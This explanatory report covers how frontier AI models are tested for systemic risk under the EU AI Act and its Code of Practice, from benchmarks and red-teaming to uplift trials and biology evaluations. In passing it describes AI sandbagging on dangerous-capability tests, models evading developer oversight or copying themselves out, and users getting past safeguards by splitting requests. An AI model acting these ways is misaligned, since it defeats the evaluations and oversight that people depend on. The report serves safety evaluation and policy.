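# Systemic-risk tests for frontier AI models: what they measure, how red-team results should guide release, and how to compare laboratories

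## What systemic risk, benchmarks and red-teaming mean

Systemic-risk testing means examining the most capable AI models for ways they could harm society at large, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. It covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their frontier models before release, and the results influence whether they release a model, to whom, and with what protections.

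Much of the vocabulary comes from the European Union. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers of the most advanced models to look for systemic risks and reduce them. The Act does not specify how to do this. The details are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, and the Commission describes it as guidance that adds no obligations to those in the Act. The Act itself binds everyone in its scope, and the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

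### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official text of the Act's definitions, sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the companies and users who build on a model.

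The condition about high-impact capabilities ties the definition to what the most advanced models can do at the time. On a literal reading, an ability that only the best models have this year could create a systemic risk now but fall outside the definition once ordinary models have it too. This is slightly odd, since the harm will not have gone away.

Capability is hard to check from outside, so the Act uses training compute as a stand-in. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a hundredth of that, 10^23 operations, as the rough threshold for a general-purpose model. The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under the European Commission's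 *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the high-impact condition, or of learning that it will, and can contest the presumption in the same notification by arguing that the model poses no systemic risk.

CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, counted GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above the 10^25 threshold. That threshold is becoming outdated. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting of the Code wrote that they had drafted it for about 5 to 15 companies, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 within a few years. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming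 months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The consolidated text of July 2026 still uses 10^25.

Passing the threshold determines who has to do the work, but it indicates very little about what the tests will find. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, argues that an advanced model is not necessarily high-risk, and that a model behind the frontier can still be dangerous in some particular respect.

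The work itself has four parts, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* sets out in a copy of the legal text. A developer has to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it fail); assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber-attack. The European Commission's Code then names four risks that every signatory must assess, whatever else it finds:

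- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, often shortened to CBRN. The concern is a model that makes it much easier for a malicious person to develop, obtain or use such weapons, or that makes an attack much worse. Accidents count too.
- Cyber offence, meaning large and sophisticated attacks on computer systems, including critical infrastructure. A model might find weaknesses in software automatically and write the code that exploits them.
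- Harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting. The targets are large populations or people who take high-stakes decisions.
- Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

Weapons and cyber offence mostly involve a person who wants to do harm. Loss of control does not require such a person, and manipulation can happen with or without one, so a single type of test cannot cover all four risks.

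### Three kinds of test

A capability test measures what a model can do when testers help it do its best, and a high score is a warning. For example, engineers might give the model hacking tools and see whether it reaches a protected database in a laboratory copy of a company's network. Elicitation is the effort to draw out the model's full ability, through better prompts, tools, extra training, more attempts and more computing time. The Code requires testers to at least match the elicitation that the relevant attackers could manage.

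A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when nobody asks it to misbehave. Testers might give it the routine job of tidying a company's files, leave an administrator's password in one of them, and count the runs in which the model uses the password to access things the job does not require.

A safeguard test measures whether refusals, filters and monitoring stop a determined user. Testers ask the version that customers will get for help with a banned weapon, disguising the request in many ways, and record the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the harmful output.

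A model's capability, its tendency to misbehave unprompted and the strength of its safeguards can differ widely. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model breaks into the laboratory network in 14 of 20 runs but never attempts an intrusion in 1,000 routine office jobs. It refuses 99 of 100 plain requests for hacking help, but a tester who splits the request into innocent-looking pieces gets the help in 30 of 100 attempts. The model is very capable, shows no sign of misbehaving unprompted, and has weak safeguards. A developer who looked only at the office jobs would conclude that the model was safe, even though any customer who learned to split requests this way could get hacking help from it.

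A weaker model might fail all 20 intrusions but misuse the stray password in 50 of the 1,000 office jobs. It has a bad tendency but little ability. That may be tolerable today, but it becomes a serious problem if the next version has the same tendency and more skill. Safeguards that sometimes fail would matter less for cyber offence with this model, because it has little offensive ability to block.

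A practical reason to keep the three measurements separate is that they can distort one another. If a model refuses to attack the laboratory network, it scores zero on a capability test whatever its skill. Under the European Commission's Code, developers should therefore look for refusals and software bugs that artificially lower scores, and give testers, as appropriate, the version with the fewest safety measures. Deliberate under-performance, or sandbagging, is harder to detect. A model that recognises a test and holds back has a dangerous propensity, but its low capability score makes it look safe.

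### Four instruments

The kind of test determines the question. Testers still have to choose a method to answer it, and the four main methods give very different kinds of evidence.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which testers run in the same way on many models. It can be used for any of the three kinds of test. Vanschoren describes several examples, including MMLU-Pro, which measures general ability, and AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, which measures how well a model resists prompts meant to draw out dangerous answers across 12 categories of hazard. Because the tasks, scoring and procedure stay the same, benchmarks are good for comparing different models or successive versions of one model. If a new model's benchmark scores are no higher than those of an older model that has already been assessed, the Code lets the developer use this as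 part of the grounds for treating the new model as no riskier.

Vanschoren notes that a fixed benchmark may miss harms that its designers did not foresee, and that expert adversaries may find ways around it. If the questions leak into the training data, the model may just reproduce memorized answers. A score on laboratory tasks supports a claim about the world only to the extent that the tasks resemble real conditions, which someone has to show separately.

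Red-teaming is an open-ended search, by people or programs, for ways to make a model or its safeguards fail. Testers follow up whatever looks promising, so they can find failures that a fixed list of tests would miss. If ten testers work for two weeks and one gets detailed weapons instructions past the filters, that proves the filters can fail, whatever the model's benchmark scores. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that these testers found no way through with the time and tools they had. Red-teaming is also a poor way to compare models, since a higher count of successes against one model may only mean that its attackers were better.

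A human uplift trial tests whether people do a harmful task better with the model than without it. Organisers randomly divide volunteers into two groups, give one the model and the other only ordinary resources such as a search engine, and set both the same task, usually a harmless stand-in for the dangerous one. Of the four instruments, this comes closest to measuring what matters for weapons risk, because a model can score well on biology questions and still be of little use to a beginner at a laboratory bench. Its weakness is small samples, which make the results imprecise. If 10 of 40 volunteers succeed without the model and 18 of 40 with it, the success rates are 25 and 45 per cent, a difference of 20 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true differences that fit the data) runs from about zero to 40 points, so the result is compatible with either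 no effect or a very large one. Volunteers also differ from real attackers, who may have more time, more money and stronger motives.

Monitoring after release gathers evidence from real use. The European Commission's Code lists methods including user feedback, rewards for people who report flaws, privacy-preserving analysis of logs, and checking public forums and known malware for traces of the model. Monitoring can reveal uses that nobody thought to test. It cannot establish that a model is safe to release, because it starts after release, and a lack of reports may only mean that nobody noticed a problem. Monitoring also depends heavily on how the developer released the model.

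### What counts as release

The legal term for releasing a model is "placing on the market", which Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines as first making it available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. The European Commission's guidance counts downloads, cloud services, integration into an application, and access through an API, which lets other software send requests to a model on the developer's servers, as ways of doing this. For testing, it helps to distinguish four forms of release by what the developer can still do if something goes wrong.

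| Form of release | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff and systems | Watch all use, change the model, switch it off |
| Staged access | A small vetted group first, wider groups later | The same, and also exclude a user or stop the widening |
| Open service | Anyone who signs up | Watch use, tighten safeguards, switch it off, though harm may spread before anyone reacts |
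| Published weights | Anyone with a copy | Stop offering the file and publish a newer version |

Internal use, which looks like no release at all, has the least clear legal position of the four. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Another exception covers models that a developer runs in its own systems for purely internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), that exception does not cover models with systemic risk. The Code goes at least as far, since its signatories undertake to assess risk during development and to count their own use of a model as use. This makes practical sense because a model could evade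 its developer's oversight before it has any customers.

The European Commission's Code lists staged access as a safety measure in its own right. A developer can at first limit the API to vetted users and withhold the weights, then admit more users as monitoring results come in.

Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with the file of weights and suitable computers can run the model without the developer. Article 3 describes the recall of an AI system as getting it returned, taking it out of service or disabling its use. A developer that offers a model as a service on its own machines can do this in minutes, because every request passes through them. It cannot do any of the three once the weights are published, because the copies are on computers that it does not control and often cannot identify, and their owners can make more. Changing the licence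 or deleting the download page affects only people who obey the licence or have not yet downloaded the weights.

Safeguards also weaken when a developer publishes a model's weights. Filters that run on the developer's servers no longer apply, and users can retrain the model to stop refusing. The developer also loses the logs it might have used to detect any of this. The Code's rules on protecting weights from theft stop applying once the weights are public. The developer must still test the model, however, because the Act exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork only if they do not pose systemic risk.

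### From scenario to retest

Testing can support a decision only if each step produces a definite result that the next step can use. CSET draws this sequence from the Code: identify a risk, analyse it, compare it with limits set beforehand, reduce it if it is too high, and repeat the process. A cyber example, again with invented figures, shows the steps.

The developer starts with a scenario, a concrete account of how the harm could happen. For example, a small criminal group with moderate skills might use the model to shut down a regional water company. To match this scenario, the test network should resemble a water company's, and the model should have the tools that such a group could buy. A second test should check whether the group could get past the safeguards. The model might complete the attack in 6 of 20 runs with its safeguards off, and testers might get usable help from the protected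 version in 4 of 200 attempts.

To turn these numbers into a release decision, the developer needs acceptance criteria, which are conditions written down before testing that define when the remaining risk is acceptable. If the results meet the criteria, the developer chooses a form of release that fits the evidence. The 4 in 200 result describes the safeguards of a hosted service, so it could support staged access or an open service. It would not support publishing the weights, for which the relevant figure is 6 in 20. If the results miss the criteria, the developer strengthens the safeguards or holds the model back, and tests again.

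The developer also has to retest a model after release if something undermines the earlier result, such as a new tool or a serious incident. Suppose the developer gives the model a program that scans networks for weaknesses. The 6 in 20 result came from a model without that program, so the developer has to run the water-company test again before customers get the new version.

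## Choosing which risks and tests to include

"Cyber offence" and "loss of control" are too broad to test directly. A developer has to turn each into a specific account of how harm could happen, then decide which part is worth measuring.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out four risks that every signatory must assess. Signatories also draw up their own list of other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, such as major accidents, damage to democratic processes and concentration of power. To judge which of these are systemic, a developer considers, among other things, how fast the harm could spread, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a handful of people could cause it. The developer then writes scenarios for each systemic risk. The Code requires only that their number and level of detail be appropriate,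 which leaves most of the method to the developer.

### From a broad risk to a scenario

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) builds cyber-offence scenarios by combining a kind of attacker, a kind of target and a route of attack. Five kinds of attacker, six kinds of target and four routes give 120 scenarios, far more than anyone can test. The methodology therefore drops implausible combinations (the least skilled attackers rarely go after well-guarded defence targets), favours those that were common in past incidents, and has cyber experts check the selection. The chosen scenarios are meant to represent enough of the risk to support a decision on whether to go ahead with a model.

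Relying on past incidents can miss attacks that have been too difficult for criminals until now. There will be few records of these attacks, yet they are the kind that a new model might make possible. It seems wise to keep a few scenarios that have no history but would become realistic if one obstacle disappeared.

The developer must also choose a unit of harm. The methodology uses US dollars for cyber offence, which makes scenarios easy to compare, but a dollar figure alone would leave out the people who fall ill after an attack on a water supply.

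### Finding the step that stops most attackers

In the scenario from the previous section, a small criminal group uses a model to shut down a regional water company. The group has to complete four steps. The probabilities below are invented, and each assumes that the group has completed the steps before it.

| Step | Chance of success without the model | Most that perfect help could multiply the overall chance |
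|---|---|---|
| Get into the office network | 50% | 2 times |
| Cross into the network that controls the pumps | 20% | 5 times |
| Work out how the controllers operate and stop the pumps | 5% | 20 times |
| Keep the water off long enough to do serious harm | 40% | 2.5 times |

The overall chance is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.002, or 1 in 500. If a model guaranteed that the group got into the office network, the overall chance would only double, to 1 in 250. If a model raised the chance of stopping the pumps from 5 to 50 per cent, the overall chance would rise tenfold, to 1 in 50. Stopping the pumps is the bottleneck, so a developer who can run only one good test should test how much a model helps with that step.

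*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) applies the same idea to real attacks. It starts with representative attack chains, drawn from more than 12,000 instances of attempted AI use in cyber-attacks and from incident data held by Google's Threat Intelligence Group and the security firm Mandiant. It then identifies the stages that are hardest for attackers and assesses whether the abilities models show in tests could make those stages easier. The data keeps the analysis close to actual practice, but records of attempted use show where attackers ask for help, which may not be where help would change the outcome.

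The bottleneck depends on the attacker. A government team may employ engineers who know the pump controllers well, so a test designed around the criminal group indicates little about what the model adds for that team. The bottleneck also changes as models improve. Once a model raises the chance of stopping the pumps to 50 per cent, the hardest step becomes crossing between the two networks, which has a 20 per cent chance of success, so the developer needs a test for that as well.

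A model can increase risk by raising the number of attacks as well as their success rate. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) divides a scenario of criminals attacking large companies into six quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attempts, three probabilities of success, and the damage per attack. In the water example, 10 groups that each make 5 attempts a year would succeed about once in ten years. If a model reduced the time and money needed for preparation so much that each group could make 50 attempts a year, they would succeed about once a year, even though no step had become easier to complete. A developer should therefore ask which steps take attackers the most time and money, as well as which ones they fail.

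### Turning the step into a test

A test of one step in an attack should start at that step. For the pumps, testers would put the model into a copy of the control network, with the controller manuals, and count how often it stops the pumps. If they only ran the whole attack from the outside, the model might fail to enter the office network in all 20 runs, and the testers would learn nothing about its skill with pump controllers. A criminal could do the break-in himself and leave the rest to the model. Tests of the whole attack are still useful for showing whether a model can link the steps without help.

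Testers also need an estimate of how the group would do without the model. A model that stops the pumps in 12 of 20 runs adds little risk if moderately skilled criminals with a search engine manage it just as often.

Even with a good comparison, a success rate of 12 out of 20 in a laboratory does not mean a 60 per cent chance of success at a real water company, where staff may notice the attack and equipment may differ. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses expert judgement to connect test scores to real-world risk. It presents nine cyber risk models, which divide attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Human experts, and language models simulating experts, then estimate what a given score on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, would mean for the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks,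 the chance of success and the harm. These estimates are probably the weakest part of the calculation, since few people have watched criminals use the newest models, but anyone who disagrees can see which number to dispute.

The same procedure works for scenarios without an attacker. In a loss-of-control scenario, a model might copy itself to an outside computer unnoticed. The developer would need a propensity test to check whether the model tries to copy itself, a capability test to check whether it can, and a safeguard test to check whether monitoring detects the copying.

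### A dual trigger and two tiers of tests

Good tests of this kind are expensive, so Vanschoren's study for the EU's Joint Research Centre proposes a way to decide which models need them. He wrote it to address the legal question of which models the EU should classify as posing systemic risk, but developers face much the same problem when they have many models and versions to check.

His "dual trigger" combines measures of general capability with safety benchmarks, which test for specific harmful behaviour. His main reason is that a model behind the frontier can still be dangerous in some particular respect. Safety benchmarks can also show harmful behaviour directly, whereas people can only infer it from a capability score. Classifying too many models burdens small companies, but dangers go unexamined if too few are classified.

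Vanschoren describes the trigger as a combination of the two measures, which could mean that a model has to score high enough on both. But his argument only works if either is enough, because a mediocre model with a dangerous speciality would never meet a requirement for high general capability.

To limit the cost, he suggests two tiers:

- Tier 1 covers every general-purpose model. It consists of cheap benchmarks of general ability and efficient checks for manipulation and loss of control, perhaps using simulated conversations. A model that stays below a set capability level and raises no red flags is generally exempt from further tests.
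- Tier 2 covers models above that level, and models meant for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure, whatever their general ability. These go through more rigorous tests for specific risks, including weapons and cyber offence.

Screening models first could save a lot of money. In an invented example, 10 of 200 models could seriously help a hacker. Full testing costs $500,000 per model, so fully testing all 200 would cost $100 million. If a cheap screen, at $5,000 per model, sends only 40 on to full testing, the total falls to $21 million. But if those 40 include only 8 of the 10 dangerous models, the other two go on the market without any test of their hacking skills.

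A weakness of the proposal is that the cyber and weapons tests come only in Tier 2. A model with modest general scores but unusual skill at finding software flaws would pass through Tier 1, even though the dual trigger was supposed to catch such models. The exception for high-risk uses helps only when the developer declares such a use, so it would miss undeclared criminal use. Cheap tests also tend to give the model few tools and attempts, so they may underestimate what it could do with more.

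Deliberate underperformance is another problem. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers prompted leading models to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities without lowering their scores on harmless ones. A screen of general ability would still have worked on those models, but the checks for manipulation and loss of control might not have.

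A simple fix is to add a short test of each scenario's bottleneck to Tier 1, and to set the pass mark so that borderline models go on to further testing. In the example, another $5,000 per model would add $1 million to the bill. The Code is already closer to this approach. A developer that wants to treat a new model as no riskier than an older one must show that this holds for each risk separately, using benchmarks relevant to that risk, and must not foresee any materially different scenario. The Code also asks for lighter tests throughout development, at points the developer sets in advance, such as a given amount of training compute or the addition of new users.

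Tier 1 would rarely exempt the largest developers' flagship models, since these would exceed any sensible capability threshold. The screen would be more useful for their smaller and specialised versions.

### What widely used benchmarks cover

A developer who has written scenarios might look for suitable tests among widely used benchmarks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) checked how far such benchmarks match the risks in the Code. The researchers chose five that were reported in public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google: MMLU, Big Bench Hard, CommonsenseQA, TruthfulQA and BBQ. They added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, for a total of 194,955 questions across the six.

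The full set of questions was too large to label by hand, so the researchers had experts label a sample of 597. The experts marked which capabilities and propensities each question tested, using 13 capabilities and 9 propensities based on the Code. The researchers then compared three language models with the experts and picked the closest match, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the whole set. Its agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

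On average, 61.6 per cent of a benchmark's relevant questions tested the tendency to hallucinate, meaning to present false information as fact, while 31.2 per cent tested unreliable performance and 17.2 per cent tested discriminatory bias. These add up to more than 100 per cent because one question can have several labels. Few questions tested dangerous capabilities. Prandi and colleagues found 31 questions on offensive cyber skills, 17 on CBRN weapons, and 5 on autonomy. They found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, or automating AI research.

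They also grouped the labels under the Code's four risks, using their own judgement, since the Code has no such mapping. The resulting percentages need some care:

| Risk | Coverage reported | Labels counted | Labels for the most relevant capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | 171,846 | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| CBRN weapons | 1.7% | 3,396 | 17 on weapons |
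| Cyber offence | 0.8% | 1,595 | 31 on offensive cyber skills |
| Loss of control | 0.4% | 844 | 5 on autonomy, none on evading oversight |

The 88.2 per cent for manipulation overstates coverage, because almost all of it comes from questions about hallucination and bias, and a model can get a history question wrong without manipulating anyone. The 642 labels that concern manipulation itself amount to about 0.3 per cent of the questions. Similarly, most of the 844 labels for loss of control are for misalignment with human intent, and Prandi and colleagues note that these mostly come from philosophy exam questions about ethical theories.

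A count like this is a good way to find risks that benchmarks leave out. If no question in a benchmark concerns evading oversight, its scores cannot be evidence about that risk. Labelling errors make little difference, since doubling the 17 weapons questions would still give only 34 out of nearly 195,000.

The number of questions labelled for a risk does not show how well they test for it. MMLU contributes 88,648 of the hallucination labels, mainly because the method treats a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. TruthfulQA contributes only 738, but its questions were written specifically to draw out falsehoods and are far better evidence. For the water company, 20 runs on a realistic control network would be more useful than 10,000 multiple-choice questions about pumps.

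The count also does not cover everything developers test. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies commission specialised and often confidential tests. Their review of company documents lists SecureBio, a biosecurity test, as used by OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is not among the six benchmarks they analysed. The number of weapons questions is therefore small partly because of which benchmarks they chose. Their finding is best read as a warning about general-purpose benchmarks as they stood in 2025. It does not establish that developers ignore weapons risk.

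### What a score is called and what it measures

A benchmark on the right subject can still fail to measure the quality it is named after, which researchers call a problem of construct validity. In their review of the literature on benchmarks, Eriksson and colleagues identify nine faults, including this one. The review covered about 110 studies, according to the Joint Research Centre's *AI benchmarking* (2025).

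In their clearest example, a model that scored highly at detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays was actually detecting chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition, which were visible in most of the positive images. When researchers removed those images, its performance fell by more than 20 per cent. The original score was real, but it would have been useless for finding untreated patients.

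Language models can use similar shortcuts. In 2023, researchers tested GPT-4 on easy problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. It regularly solved problems posted before 5 September 2021 and none of those posted later, which suggests that it had memorised the answers.

Eriksson and colleagues cite work showing that scores on many safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA and ETHICS, correlate closely with general ability. If a safety score mostly reflects general ability, the dual trigger is weaker because its two parts measure nearly the same thing, and a more capable model will tend to look safer. Before using a safety benchmark as a separate trigger, a developer should check that it can distinguish between models of similar general ability.

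Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, found related problems across 210 safety benchmarks. They describe how benchmark designers turn an idea such as "harm" into a set of prompts, reduce the model's answers to labels, and then reduce the labels to a number. Each step can lose part of the original idea, so halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm to users.

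Of the 210 benchmarks, 81 per cent test only risks that the designers defined beforehand, and 68 per cent use single isolated exchanges, which cannot show manipulation that builds up over a long conversation. Only 34 per cent include a statement of the risks they leave out. 79 per cent rely mainly or wholly on pass or fail rates, so a rude remark and usable instructions for making a weapon can each count as one failure.

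A failure rate also doesn't show how often the tested situation arises. Two chat services might each use a model that gives a harmful answer to 2 per cent of harmful requests. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful on the first service and 1 in 10,000 on the second, the first will produce 20 harmful answers per million requests and the second will produce 2. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend combining benchmark results with estimates of real use. This approach works for common harms, but much less well for mass-casualty weapons, where a single success could be catastrophic and nobody has reliable figures on attempts.

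Testers can check a test's validity before relying on it. For a benchmark on attacking control systems, they could see whether experienced control engineers score much higher than other programmers. They could remove clues that give away the answer and run the benchmark again. They could also compare a few models on both the benchmark and a realistic network, to see whether the models rank in the same order. Under the Code, developers can support a claim that results apply outside the laboratory by documenting how the test environment differs from real conditions.

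### A checklist for coverage

An outside reader can use these questions to judge whether a developer's tests cover its own scenarios:

- Does each scenario name a target, a route to harm and an attacker, or make clear that there is no attacker? Has the developer explained which scenarios it left out?
- If you write out the steps of a scenario and put the relevant test beside each one, which steps have no test, and is there a good reason?
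- Does a test measure the bottleneck itself, starting at that step and giving the model the tools that this attacker would have?
- Is there an estimate of how well the attacker would do without the model?
- Where the scenario depends on the model misbehaving unprompted, is there a propensity test? Where it depends on someone getting past the filters, is there a safeguard test?
- If a cheap screen exempted the model from further tests, would that screen have caught a model that was good at this one step and mediocre at everything else?
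- If you replace the name of each benchmark with a plain description of what the model had to do, does the developer's conclusion still follow?
- What result would have led the developer to conclude that the scenario had become realistic? If no possible score would have done so, the test does not cover the scenario.

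## Testing for weapons and cyber-attack capability

Testers can let a model attack a copy of a company's network, but they cannot test for biological weapons capability as directly. Nobody wants to produce a real weapon as a test, and much of the danger depends on how far the model would help a person at a laboratory bench. Developers therefore rely on indirect evidence, ranging from exam questions, which are cheap but far from real work, to trials with people in a laboratory, which are slow and expensive but include the practical work. The same kinds of tests would work for chemical weapons, but the examples below are biological because those are the best-documented public tests.

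### Knowledge and troubleshooting questions

The simplest tests measure what a model knows. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives results for an OpenAI model released in November 2026. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, used several question sets, including World-Class Biology, which covers highly specialised topics. Scored by the share of correct answers, GPT-6.2 Astra did far better than the median PhD-level expert on every set. These tests don't measure whether the model would find the right fact when a confused beginner describes a problem badly.

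SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is closer to laboratory work. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, many of which require the model to find out why an experiment went wrong or how to fix it. Textbooks often lack the answers because people learn them from their own mistakes.

Models do very well on the test. About three dozen leading experts, each answering part of it, averaged 22 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94 per cent of virologists on questions from their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research non-profit. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 per cent, and about the same on a revised version that SecureBio designed to be harder to solve by shortcuts. The similar scores make it less likely that the model was exploiting clues in the wording.

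The top score has not changed much recently. Hindustan Times reported 55 to 61 per cent for the leading models earlier in 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra scored only about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and did worse than it on World-Class Biology. Models may have stopped improving at this kind of question, or many of the remaining questions may have disputable answers, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

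Anyone comparing VCT scores should check which questions the model answered. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts 279 questions in the full test but gives results for only the 107 that don't need images. (Hindustan Times counts 322, probably from an earlier version.) SecureBio also leaves out questions that the model refused to answer, so its scores do not describe what an ordinary customer would get.

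According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the VCT excludes explicitly hazardous material, so a high score is evidence of practical virology skill that could be misused. The test also does not measure the ability to get materials or do the work by hand.

A model's score may also not predict how well a person performs with its help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models scored 28 per cent on the VCT, slightly above the expert average.

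Yet models working alone often did better than novices working with models. The novices did not get all the help the models could give, perhaps because they asked the wrong questions or did not recognise a good answer. A developer who reports only the model's own score will therefore tend to overstate what a novice gets from it today. The gap could shrink quickly if models get better at asking users for missing information.

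### Long tasks and expert grading

Real projects involve many decisions, and an early mistake can ruin the rest. Tests of long planning tasks are meant to capture this. The model, or a person using it, produces a plan, and experts grade it against a rubric that lists what a good plan should contain. The baseline is usually a plan written by an expert or by people without the model.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) is a harmless version built from the records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects. In each of its 20 tasks, an AI agent (a model that can use tools and act over many steps) receives the evidence a laboratory had at some point and must choose what to do next. Graders check its answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 per cent of the criteria and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 per cent.

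These agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge. This matters for weapons tests because a user with some training could supply such a hint, while a novice probably could not. The grading may be a little harsh, because the laboratory's actual decision is not always the only good one. The benchmark has 20 tasks with one run each, and a company wrote it, so it is better for identifying a type of weakness than for measuring its size.

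Agents have got much further on tasks done entirely on a computer. *ABC-Bench* (2026) combines biology with software work, and leading models match or exceed human experts on it. In a separate check, an older OpenAI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled pieces of DNA. A robot can therefore do some of the manual work that would otherwise stop a novice, although someone still needs access to the robot.

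In one SecureBio test, an agent tries to reproduce published biological AI tools. GPT-6.2 Astra without its biological safeguards achieved between 77.9 and 106.6 per cent of the published performance, depending on the tool. A second test measures whether an agent can get past the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. The model scored 69.8 per cent, compared with 72.8 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. These checks are meant to stop people whom a model has already helped, so a high score on this test weakens one reason not to worry about high scores on other tests.

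*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to run a simulated laboratory project lasting several weeks, with harmless organisms. The model had to design the experiment, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no guidance once the run had started. OpenAI had not yet decided what result would be concerning, so it is hard to see how the test could affect a release, though it may provide a baseline for later models.

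OpenAI also asked two pandemic experts to test whether the model could come up with new biological threats from open-ended prompts. They found it weak at combining known ideas into new ones. This result is mildly reassuring about unprecedented weapons, but an attacker could copy a known weapon without any new ideas.

### A trial with 153 novices

None of these tests covers hands-on laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test of it, in the largest public trial of its kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

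Participants worked alone on five tasks: measuring liquids, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus that laboratories commonly use as a tool, and measuring genetic material. Together, these tasks resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers supplied a laboratory, safety training and an inventory of materials, but no instructions. Both groups had four hours of training in using AI. The model group could use leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the safety filters that might have blocked their questions. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

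The main measure Hong and colleagues registered in advance was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks (cells, DNA and virus), and almost nobody completed all three.

| Measure | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
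| Grew cells successfully, among those who attended nearly all sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| Estimate for a typical task, pooling all five | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The difference on the main measure was far from statistically significant. Models seem to have helped most with growing cells. The difference on this task narrowly missed significance among all participants but reached it among those who attended regularly, and the model group succeeded about six days earlier. It also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

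The last row of the table comes from a statistical model that combines the results of all the tasks. It estimates that novices were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task with an AI model as without one, and that the probability that AI models helped at all is 85.5 per cent. A novice with a 20 per cent chance of success without an AI model would have about a 28 per cent chance with one, with an interval of about 15 to 52 per cent. The researchers chose this analysis after the main results proved too sparse, so it deserves less weight than a measure fixed in advance.

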